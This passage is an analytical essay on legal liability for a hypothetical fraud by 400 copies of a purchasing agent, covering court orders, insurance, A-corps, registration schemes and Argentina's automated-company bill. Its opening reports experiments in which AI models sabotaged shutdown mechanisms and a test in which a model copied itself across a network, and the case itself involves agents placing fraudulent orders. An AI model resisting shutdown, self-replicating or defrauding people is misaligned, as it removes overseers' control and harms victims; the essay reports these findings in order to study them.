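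Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research on whether models' concern for their own survival extends to their copies. In Palisade's first experiments, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the mechanism meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the prompt told it to allow "the machine", rather than itself, to be shut down. When the prompt said that the computer held the model's only copy and that the model would never run again, resistance rose in every model that had already shown some. Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models treat the survival of a copy as partly their own.

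Later work gives reason for caution about that conclusion. Perez cites a follow-up paper by the same Palisade researchers, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Its title attributes the behaviour to unfinished work and limits it to some models. A model that keeps running to finish its task need not care about its copies. Changing the wording from "yourself" to "the machine" also affected only o3, so that result is weak evidence about models in general.

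The result matters to anyone carrying out a stop order, whatever explains the resistance. Perez reviews several mathematical results that also suggest agents may resist shutdown, including a proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that agents meeting modest conditions will often try to prevent a shutdown, or sometimes to cause one. Perez concludes that a stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation. Dogwood should revoke the keys from outside before stopping the copies and should not announce the plan in messages the copies can read.

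A court can order all 400 copies to stop without deciding whether they are one agent or many, because stopping a copy prevents further harm whether or not it has goals or fears a penalty. Deterrence is a more ambitious aim, and nobody has shown that a penalty would deter a deployed purchasing agent.

### Punishing one copy or examining a whole lineage

Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could "arrest" an agent's core software, as it can arrest a ship. The core of Cedar's agent is a set of weights shared by all 400 copies and any agents that Birch's other customers run. Arresting the weights would restrain all of these agents for what one of them did. The order would reach a fault in the weights, but if the fault was in one copy's memory, it would needlessly penalize everyone else who uses them.

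People who run harmless descendants have a strong objection to such an order. They did not place the fraudulent orders, and their own training may have removed the fault. A US court accepted a similar objection after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, when the government imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. In *Hornbeck*, a district judge blocked the "blanket moratorium", faulting the government for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government replaced the blocked order with another to the same effect, and the episode also shows the harm a broad stop can do. Deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

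A model's descent from a faulty one should trigger a test, and any restriction should depend on the result. The test needs few runs if the fault is common. Suppose a descendant passes if it commits no more than two frauds in 200 runs. A version as bad as Birch's, at 40 frauds per 1,000 runs, would pass about 1% of the time, and one as clean as Aster's, at 2 per 1,000, would fail about 1% of the time. Some of the test settings should resemble Cedar's, since fine-tuned models can look safe until a prompt resembles their training data.

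Even a cheap test would burden hobbyists if the legal order covered every descendant of a popular base model. The duty to test should therefore depend on what the agent can do. A descendant that drafts recipes and cannot make purchases needs no fraud test, but one that spends other people's money should pass the test before it continues without supervision. Until the result is in, the operator could keep it running with a person approving each purchase.

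### An order for the purchasing case

Dogwood should immediately suspend ordering by all 399 copies, and by the copy that placed the fraudulent orders if it still exists. It should tell every customer why and preserve the copies' memories and logs. The copies should resume ordering only with new settings, a spending limit and a corrected model, and only after an independent tester finds that their fraud rate is close to Aster's 2 per 1,000. The court should not require immediate deletion, because sealed storage stops the agent just as well and keeps the evidence that Aster, Birch and the victim need.

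**Birch** should stop supplying this version, warn all its customers, and offer them a retrained version with test results from before and after the retraining. It should also instruct them to delete the old files, as Rite Aid had to instruct its third parties, and report which customers have confirmed the deletion. An order against Birch does not automatically bind a customer who refuses, so the regulator may have to bring a separate case.

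**Aster** should not have to withdraw its model. The model's own fraud rate is low, and withdrawing it would not affect copies already downloaded but would hurt people whose descendant models have done nothing wrong. Aster should publish a warning that ordinary fine-tuning can make the model dishonest, along with the test that reveals it. If the test on comparable models described earlier showed that Aster's model is unusually weak, a court could reasonably require Aster to stop promoting the old version and offer a sturdier one instead.

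## Arranging in advance for someone who can be sued and can pay

A court order can stop the copies, but it cannot compensate victims if the company responsible lacks the money to pay. Cedar could have paid a sixth of the loss before it sold its business and a thirtieth afterwards. Lawmakers have to deal with this shortfall before any harm happens, because insurers don't sell cover for losses that have already occurred. They could require anyone who runs an agent to register a responsible person, hold a minimum amount of capital, buy liability insurance, or put the agent in its own legal entity.

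### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful or to avoid risky activities. For example, Cedar had no reason to buy the $30,000 spending check described earlier, because a 1% chance of losing its $1 million business was an expected loss of only $10,000.

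The same arithmetic explains why companies like Cedar seldom buy insurance voluntarily. Cedar's share of the loss is $3 million, so covering a 1% chance of that loss would cost an insurer $30,000 on average. Cedar would therefore pay a premium of at least $30,000 to avoid an expected loss of $10,000, and most of the benefit would go to a stranger.

Copying makes the problem worse. A taxi firm that wants to make twice as many trips has to buy more cabs, which its creditors can seize. Cedar could go from 400 copies to 800 by renting more computing power, which would double the harm it might do but add almost nothing to what it owns.

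### What each requirement would have paid

A **registered responsible person** is someone whose name the operator must record before the agent starts work. Companies, ships and road vehicles must already be registered. Blycha and colleagues point out that registration doesn't prevent them from causing harm, but it ensures that someone identifiable has to answer for it. If AI agents had a registered responsible person, a victim could skip much of the tracing described earlier.

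The registered person might not be able to pay, though. They could be an employee or a relative with no savings. If the law made that person liable for everything the copies did, few honest people would take the job at a business worth $1 million. It would be more practical to make them personally liable only if they let the agent run without legally required insurance.

**Minimum capital** is the money that owners must put into a company before it may operate. If the law required $10,000 per company, splitting Cedar into 400 companies would take $4 million, four times what the business is worth, so the owners would probably give up the idea. If they went ahead anyway, the victim would get only $10,000 from the company at fault. If the value of the business counts as capital, Cedar could still meet the requirement by splitting into 100 companies worth $10,000 each, without the owners adding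 any money.

A larger minimum would compensate victims better but would tie up a lot of money. If 100 deployers each had a 1% yearly chance of owing $3 million, together they would have to set aside $300 million to cover losses that average $3 million a year. Companies can also spend their capital on ordinary business, so the money may be gone when a victim needs it.

**Compulsory insurance** pools the same risk. A $5 million policy would have covered Cedar's $3 million share. With $0.6 million from Aster and $2.4 million from Birch, the victim would have received the full $6 million, whether or not Cedar had sold its business. Splitting Cedar would no longer help its owners, because each of the 400 companies would need its own $5 million policy, and the one at fault could still pay.

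The table shows what the victim would receive if each company pays only its own share of the fault.

| Arrangement | Paid towards Cedar's $3 million share | Victim's total |
|---|---|---|
| None, after the sale to Dogwood | $200,000 | $3.2 million |
| Registered responsible person | $200,000, plus anything that person owes and can pay | $3.2 million or more |
| $10,000 minimum capital, 400 companies | $10,000 | $3.01 million |
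| $5 million liability policy | $3 million | $6 million |
| Separate legal entity that still owns the $1 million business | $1 million | $4 million |

Under joint and several liability, the victim recovers in full whether or not Cedar is insured, and Cedar's policy protects the other two companies. With the policy in place, Aster would pay $0.6 million instead of $1 million, and Birch $2.4 million instead of $4 million. Birch would therefore have good reason to refuse to supply uninsured deployers.

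Insurance also helps when the modifier is a hobbyist with no assets, the case where the mixed rule suggested earlier would fail. Aster would pay $0.6 million and Cedar would owe the remaining $5.4 million. The policy would cover $5 million of that, and Cedar's own assets would cover $0.4 million. Without the policy, the victim would receive at most $1.6 million.

A surety bond resembles insurance, but the bonding company pays valid claims up to a fixed sum and then recovers the money from the operator. Blycha and colleagues describe a scheme by Kevin Werbach with three levels of registration. The basic level gives an agent an identifier. The standard level also records its function, deployer, data permissions and degree of autonomy, and gives the deployer some legal protection in return. Full registration adds a bond. Because a bonding company expects to be repaid, it would probably want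 security, and Cedar could not offer enough for a $3 million bond. Bonds would therefore keep more small operators out of the market than insurance would.

### What a useful policy would have to cover

A requirement to "have insurance" could still leave the victim with nothing, because many policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. Cedar dissolved soon after the fraud, so its cover might have lapsed before the victim sued. The law would have to require cover for claims made some years later. It should also let the victim claim directly from the insurer, as Britain's Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 does when the insured company is insolvent or has dissolved.

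Insurers also usually refuse to pay for fraud by the policyholder. An insurer could argue that the orders Cedar's agent placed were Cedar's fraud, even though nobody at Cedar intended it. A compulsory policy should exclude only fraud that a human planned or knew about.

A single flaw could produce many claims at once. Car insurers can predict their yearly losses because one driver's crash does not make other drivers crash, but agents with the same weights may all fail on the same trigger. If an insurer sold $5 million policies to 50 deployers of Birch's agent, one planted web page might cost it $250 million in a week. Insurers therefore need to know which agents share ancestors, and they could use the ancestry tests described earlier to find out. To cover very large losses, American nuclear reactor operators each buy private insurance and promise to contribute to a common pool if an accident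 costs more than that insurance covers. A pool for deployers of one base model would work similarly, though careful deployers would have to help pay for careless ones.

The amount of cover should depend on what the agents can do. American law has required most interstate trucking companies to carry $750,000 of cover since the 1980s, but inflation has removed much of its value. For purchasing agents, a rule could base the cover on the total that all of an operator's copies may spend. An operator that doubled its copies would have to double its cover or halve each copy's spending limit.

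Premiums could also restore the incentive to take care. Suppose an insurer adds 40% to its average loss to cover costs and profit. It would charge Cedar $42,000 without the spending check and very little with it, so the $30,000 check would pay for itself. This works only if the insurer can verify that the check is in place, which it could do using the action logs.

### What insurers cover so far

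The insurance market had only partly adapted to AI by early 2026. A standard business liability policy mainly covers injury, property damage and some harms from advertising, so it would not have paid for the victim's financial loss even without an AI exclusion. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, began offering optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional firms.

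Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling policies that pay legal claims when an AI product performs worse than expected. That condition could be a problem for the victim, because Birch's agent had committed fraud at the same rate ever since Birch finished training it. AIUC, a start-up that also launched in 2025, links cover for AI agents to an audit against its own safety standard. An audit that compared the agent with the model it came from would have revealed the rise from 2 to 40 frauds per 1,000 runs.

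If a legislature made insurance compulsory tomorrow, it might find few companies willing to sell it at a price small deployers could afford. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, and partly addressed this problem by capping their liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. The European Commission did not turn this into law. A cap of €1 million would have left much of Cedar's share unpaid, but a low requirement that insurers can meet may be a reasonable way to start.

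### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose putting the agent in an A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. The A-corp could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. A public registry would record its owners, and a change of ownership would take effect only once recorded there.

The owners would give a secret cryptographic key to an AI manager, which could do anything the law allowed the A-corp to do. The manager could issue tokens with narrower powers to other AIs and cancel them at any time. If Cedar had been an A-corp, its manager might have given each of the 400 copies a token to order from approved suppliers, up to $2,000 per order, until the end of the year. A supplier's computer would check the token against the registry in a fraction of a second and refuse any order over the limit. The signatures would also make a suspicious order traceable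 through the token and the manager to the owners.

Every act with a valid certificate would count as the A-corp's own. A company can sometimes avoid paying for an employee who acted outside the job, as the California hospital did. An A-corp could not use that defence because the law would not recognise any separate actor within it. The victim of the fraudulent orders would not have to show which copy placed them. But an act without a certificate would not be the A-corp's, so if a copy pretended to be a human customer, the victim would have to rely on ordinary tracing.

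Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability by default, for two reasons. First, owners would still lose what they had invested, and courts could still hold liable those who directed the wrong or abused the company. If no human could have prevented the harm, making the owner pay more would not deter anyone. Second, limited liability would encourage people to register their agents. Arbel and colleagues eventually want registration to be compulsory, which would make this reason much weaker. They say they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

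An A-corp is a better defendant for the victim than Cedar, but it has no more money. If Cedar had been an A-corp with the same $1 million business, it would still have been $2 million short. Recording changes of ownership would not stop the A-corp from selling its business cheaply to Dogwood, because selling assets does not change who owns the company. An A-corp would need the same insurance as any other deployer.

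### Whether A-corps would sort AIs by their goals

Arbel and colleagues also claim that A-corps would solve thick identification, the problem of telling which AIs act together as one agent. They don't propose that anyone look inside the models to find out. They expect AIs with shared goals to group themselves, for the following reasons:

1. An agent needs resources to achieve any goal. Above all it needs computing, since without it the agent cannot run.
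2. The A-corp holds those resources, and whoever has the key can spend them.
3. An AI that holds the key will therefore give wide powers only to AIs that share its goals, and narrow powers to the rest.
4. Some AIs will choose badly. Their A-corps will waste money on conflicting projects, run out of computing and disappear.
5. The A-corps that survive will act as single agents, and a fine on one of them will hurt everything its AIs are trying to achieve.

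The paper illustrates the third step with two copies of Claude, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. Their weights are identical, but they might cooperate or compete. If Istanbul-Claude holds the key, it can start by letting Copenhagen-Claude compare the prices of cars to the airport, and extend the permission if all goes well. A court would fine the A-corp without having to decide whether the two copies are one agent.

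This is an argument from economics, and there is little evidence that current agents behave this way. The fourth step has a more serious flaw. An A-corp disappears by running out of money, and if it ran out because its agents committed fraud, the victims would be among its unpaid creditors. Bankruptcy would also fail to remove an A-corp whose frauds were profitable and went undetected. The human owner weakens the mechanism further. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could take out all the assets as dividends and wind the A-corp up. A fine does little to deter AIs that work for a company whose owner regularly empties its account.

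The claim also has to hold up against agents and owners who don't cooperate.

A fork takes a copy of the weights with it. Arbel and colleagues reply that weights without money are harmless, like DNA in a test tube. Without an A-corp, the copy would be "unbanked" and have no funds. A company that sells computing would also prefer customers it could sue. Even inside an A-corp, every new copy uses resources that the first one could have used.

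The reply is persuasive when an agent needs to rent expensive computers and has no human help. It is weaker if a person takes the files. An employee who left Cedar with Birch's weights could register a new A-corp and fund it legally, and a fine on Cedar would not affect the new company. An agent might also get computing without paying. Blycha and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a small network in four out of five trials. The researchers had made breaking in trivially easy, so the test shows that the model could copy itself and keep running, but not that it could defeat real security.

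**An owner registers many A-corps.** The reply is that registration and capital cost money, and that dividing an organisation makes it harder to run. AT&T, for example, has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T has little reason to hide from a $6 million claim, whereas the New York family described earlier divided 300 taxis among 150 companies. Suppose registration costs $100. Splitting Cedar into 20 A-corps would cost $2,000 and reduce its expected bill from $10,000 to $500. Splitting it into 400 would cost $40,000, more than it could save. Fees would therefore discourage extreme splitting but leave moderate splitting profitable. A policy for each A-corp would make moderate splitting unprofitable too.

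Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would fail, because people do not always choose the agent that harms them and some customers prefer not to ask questions. They would require agents that take significant public actions to have an A-corp, and require businesses to check that the agents they deal with have one. A business that failed to check could become jointly liable for the harm. A lighter version would apply only in risky fields, such as finance and health care.

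The duty to check would give some victims a second defendant who can pay, such as a payment company that had handled an unregistered agent's money. It might also harm the victim in the purchasing case, because a supplier that accepted orders without checking the certificate would have broken the rule itself, and Cedar could argue that the supplier should bear part of the loss. The duty would do little against an agent that breaks into computers, because such an agent doesn't present credentials to anyone.

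### Ships and Roman funds

Maritime law and Roman law each provided a way to attach a debt to something other than the owner's whole fortune. Leibo and colleagues use the ship example described earlier to show how a court might reach an agent with no known owner, such as a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They also argue that legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can separate, so an agent could be sanctioned without gaining a vote or any of the other rights people have.

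Suing a ship works well because the ship is valuable and hard to replace, so its owner will usually offer a guarantee, often from an insurer, to get it back. Seizing one copy of an open-weight agent gives its owner no reason to do the same, since another download is free. International conventions also require tankers that carry more than 2,000 tonnes of heavy oil to have insurance for pollution damage. This requirement is easier to apply to AI than seizure, because a policy keeps its value however many copies exist.

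The Roman peculium, the fund that capped what a master owed for a slave's dealings, resembles an A-corp's assets. Roman law had safeguards that a modern fund would need too. Creditors could claim any money the master had dishonestly removed from the fund, and they could sue him for up to a year after he sold the slave. A similar rule would have let the victim pursue Cedar's owners for the $200,000 and anything else they had taken out. A fund for agents would also need a minimum size, which the Roman rule did not set.

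### Registering copies as they appear

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha and colleagues proposed in November 2026, keeps legal responsibility with people and companies. A register would link each agent to one responsible legal person and to machine-readable documents stating what the agent may do. Before the agent carried out any significant act, software would check the act against those documents and allow it, refuse it or refer it to a human.

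AULA deals with copying more directly than the A-corp. A "replicant" is any agent that another agent creates, either a duplicate or a helper with a different job. The responsible person would decide in advance whether an agent may create replicants, how many, for what purpose, on which computers and with what spending limit. Every replicant would need its own entry, listed under the agent that created it, before it acted. Cancelling the first agent's authority would also cancel that of all the agents beneath it. No agent could approve a request from a replicant it had created. The documents could also make the responsible person liable for replicants that broke these rules.

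If Cedar had registered its 400 copies this way, the victim could have looked up the entry for the copy that placed the orders. A spending limit might have blocked the orders, but its usefulness would have depended on who set it. Cedar set none, and registration would not have imposed one unless the law fixed a maximum.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that AULA cannot keep people from running an open-weight model on their own hardware. Banks, airlines and other registered businesses would refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, so AULA would offer more protection as a larger share of agents registered. They therefore want registration to start before agents are widespread. Governments would also have to consider who controls the system, because Nooriam, the company that developed AULA's two protocols, currently also specifies, tests and certifies them. Blycha and colleagues suggest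 that an independent standards body could eventually take over, and they recommend that the registry itself be independent of every company that makes or runs AI.

AULA makes insurance easier to sell, because an insurer can price a risk more accurately if it knows how many copies of an agent exist and how much each is allowed to spend. It does not itself provide money, so a responsible company with only $200,000 in the bank still cannot pay a large claim.

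### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina has come close to testing some of these ideas. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog by the three scholars who proposed the A-corp, reports that the government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 to allow "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents. Such a company would have to declare the automation in its charter and put "Automatizada" in its name. It would be liable, with its own assets, for harm its agents caused. President Javier Milei defended the plan in the *Financial Times*, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked it, warning that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial and political systems.

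The three scholars approve of making the company liable, but say the bill lacks the registry, keys and owner disclosure that would let a victim find the right company. They reply to Harari that AI agents will enter the economy anyway, and that registration would at least make them visible and their assets reachable.

The proposal is part of a reform meant to replace a company law in force since 1972. The deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended it before a Senate committee in June (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). Critics raised concerns about liability, state supervision, money laundering and jobs.

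In August the government backed down. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced on 19 August that every automated company would need a responsible natural or legal person. She wanted to prevent responsibility from being hidden behind the company. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) also attributes the change to objections raised in the previous weeks. The government had not settled the final wording, and the full Senate could not vote before the second week of September. On 2 October, Abel's *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (2026) still described the plan as a bill. Abel thought it reflected some politicians' and billionaires' fascination with technology more than a real business opportunity.

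The August change would help a victim find someone to sue, but that defendant might be unable to pay. A "legal person" can be a company, so an automated company with no money could name another company with no money as its responsible person. Bullrich spoke of requiring competence to control automated systems, but a competent person may still be unable to pay. If Cedar had been an automated company under either version, it would have had $200,000 in assets of its own after the sale. A short clause requiring insurance would help victims more than the word "Automatizada".

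### Whether an agent needs a legal status

Some scholars think a separate legal status for AI agents would be dangerous. *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), by the law professor Lynn LoPucki, warns about companies that no human controls. Shawn Bayern, another law professor, had shown that such companies might already be possible in the United States. Someone would form a limited liability company, write an agreement that puts software in charge, and then withdraw as its only member. LoPucki argued that these companies would do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to punish is an advantage. No single government could enforce a ban, because companies can easily move to a new jurisdiction and states compete to register them.

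This criticism applies less to an A-corp than to Bayern's ownerless company, because an A-corp must have human owners on record. It still applies to the plan to register A-corps through the states, because a state that earns registration fees has a reason to ask few questions about who the owners are. Arbel and colleagues see arguments for a single federal registry but do not defend one in detail.

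Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, agree that AI systems can already operate limited liability companies in several states without constant human oversight, but they reject personhood for the AI itself. They would have the law attribute an AI agent's conduct to an identifiable human or company. Courts already do this in several fields. American statutes on electronic commerce let software form a contract that no human has reviewed, and the decision to use the software counts as the necessary intention. Companies can commit crimes although they have no minds. In their view, these rules achieve in practice what personhood would, and they keep responsibility with humans.

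Arbel and colleagues reply that humans cannot fully control their agents, but that point concerns deterrence. For compensation, the two positions lead to almost the same result. Whether Cedar owes $3 million as the company that used the agent or an A-corp owes it for its own act, the debtor can pay no more than $1 million unless someone required it to insure.

O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, takes a position between the two: he would impose legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights. One reason is that an employer is automatically liable only if the employee has committed a wrong, and a thing with no duties cannot commit one. The alternative is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe thinks this question will become harder to answer as agents do things no human can, such as copying themselves and dealing with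 hundreds of people at once. The answer is easy in the purchasing case, since a human who placed those orders would plainly have committed fraud. His approach would matter more if 400 copies acting together caused harm, though each had done something innocent.

Keeping liability on humans and firms is hardest when an agent has no traceable owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, points out that owners may deliberately make themselves untraceable. A tax-filing service whose owner can't be found, for example, pays no tax, so it can undercut its competitors. He would treat such agents as property. An agent that investigators can trace to its creator would belong to the creator, and any other would belong to the first person who gains access and takes control. The government could pay a bounty for agents that are not otherwise worth capturing.

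Fagan's rule would give harmful ownerless agents a new owner, but it raises the successor problem again. If the new owner had to pay for harm the agent had already done, nobody would want to capture it. If the new owner did not have to pay, Cedar's owners could have escaped their debt by abandoning the 400 copies instead of selling them. It would be better to protect the new owner from old claims and keep the old owner's insurance in force to cover those claims. This is only possible if someone bought the policy before the first copy started work.
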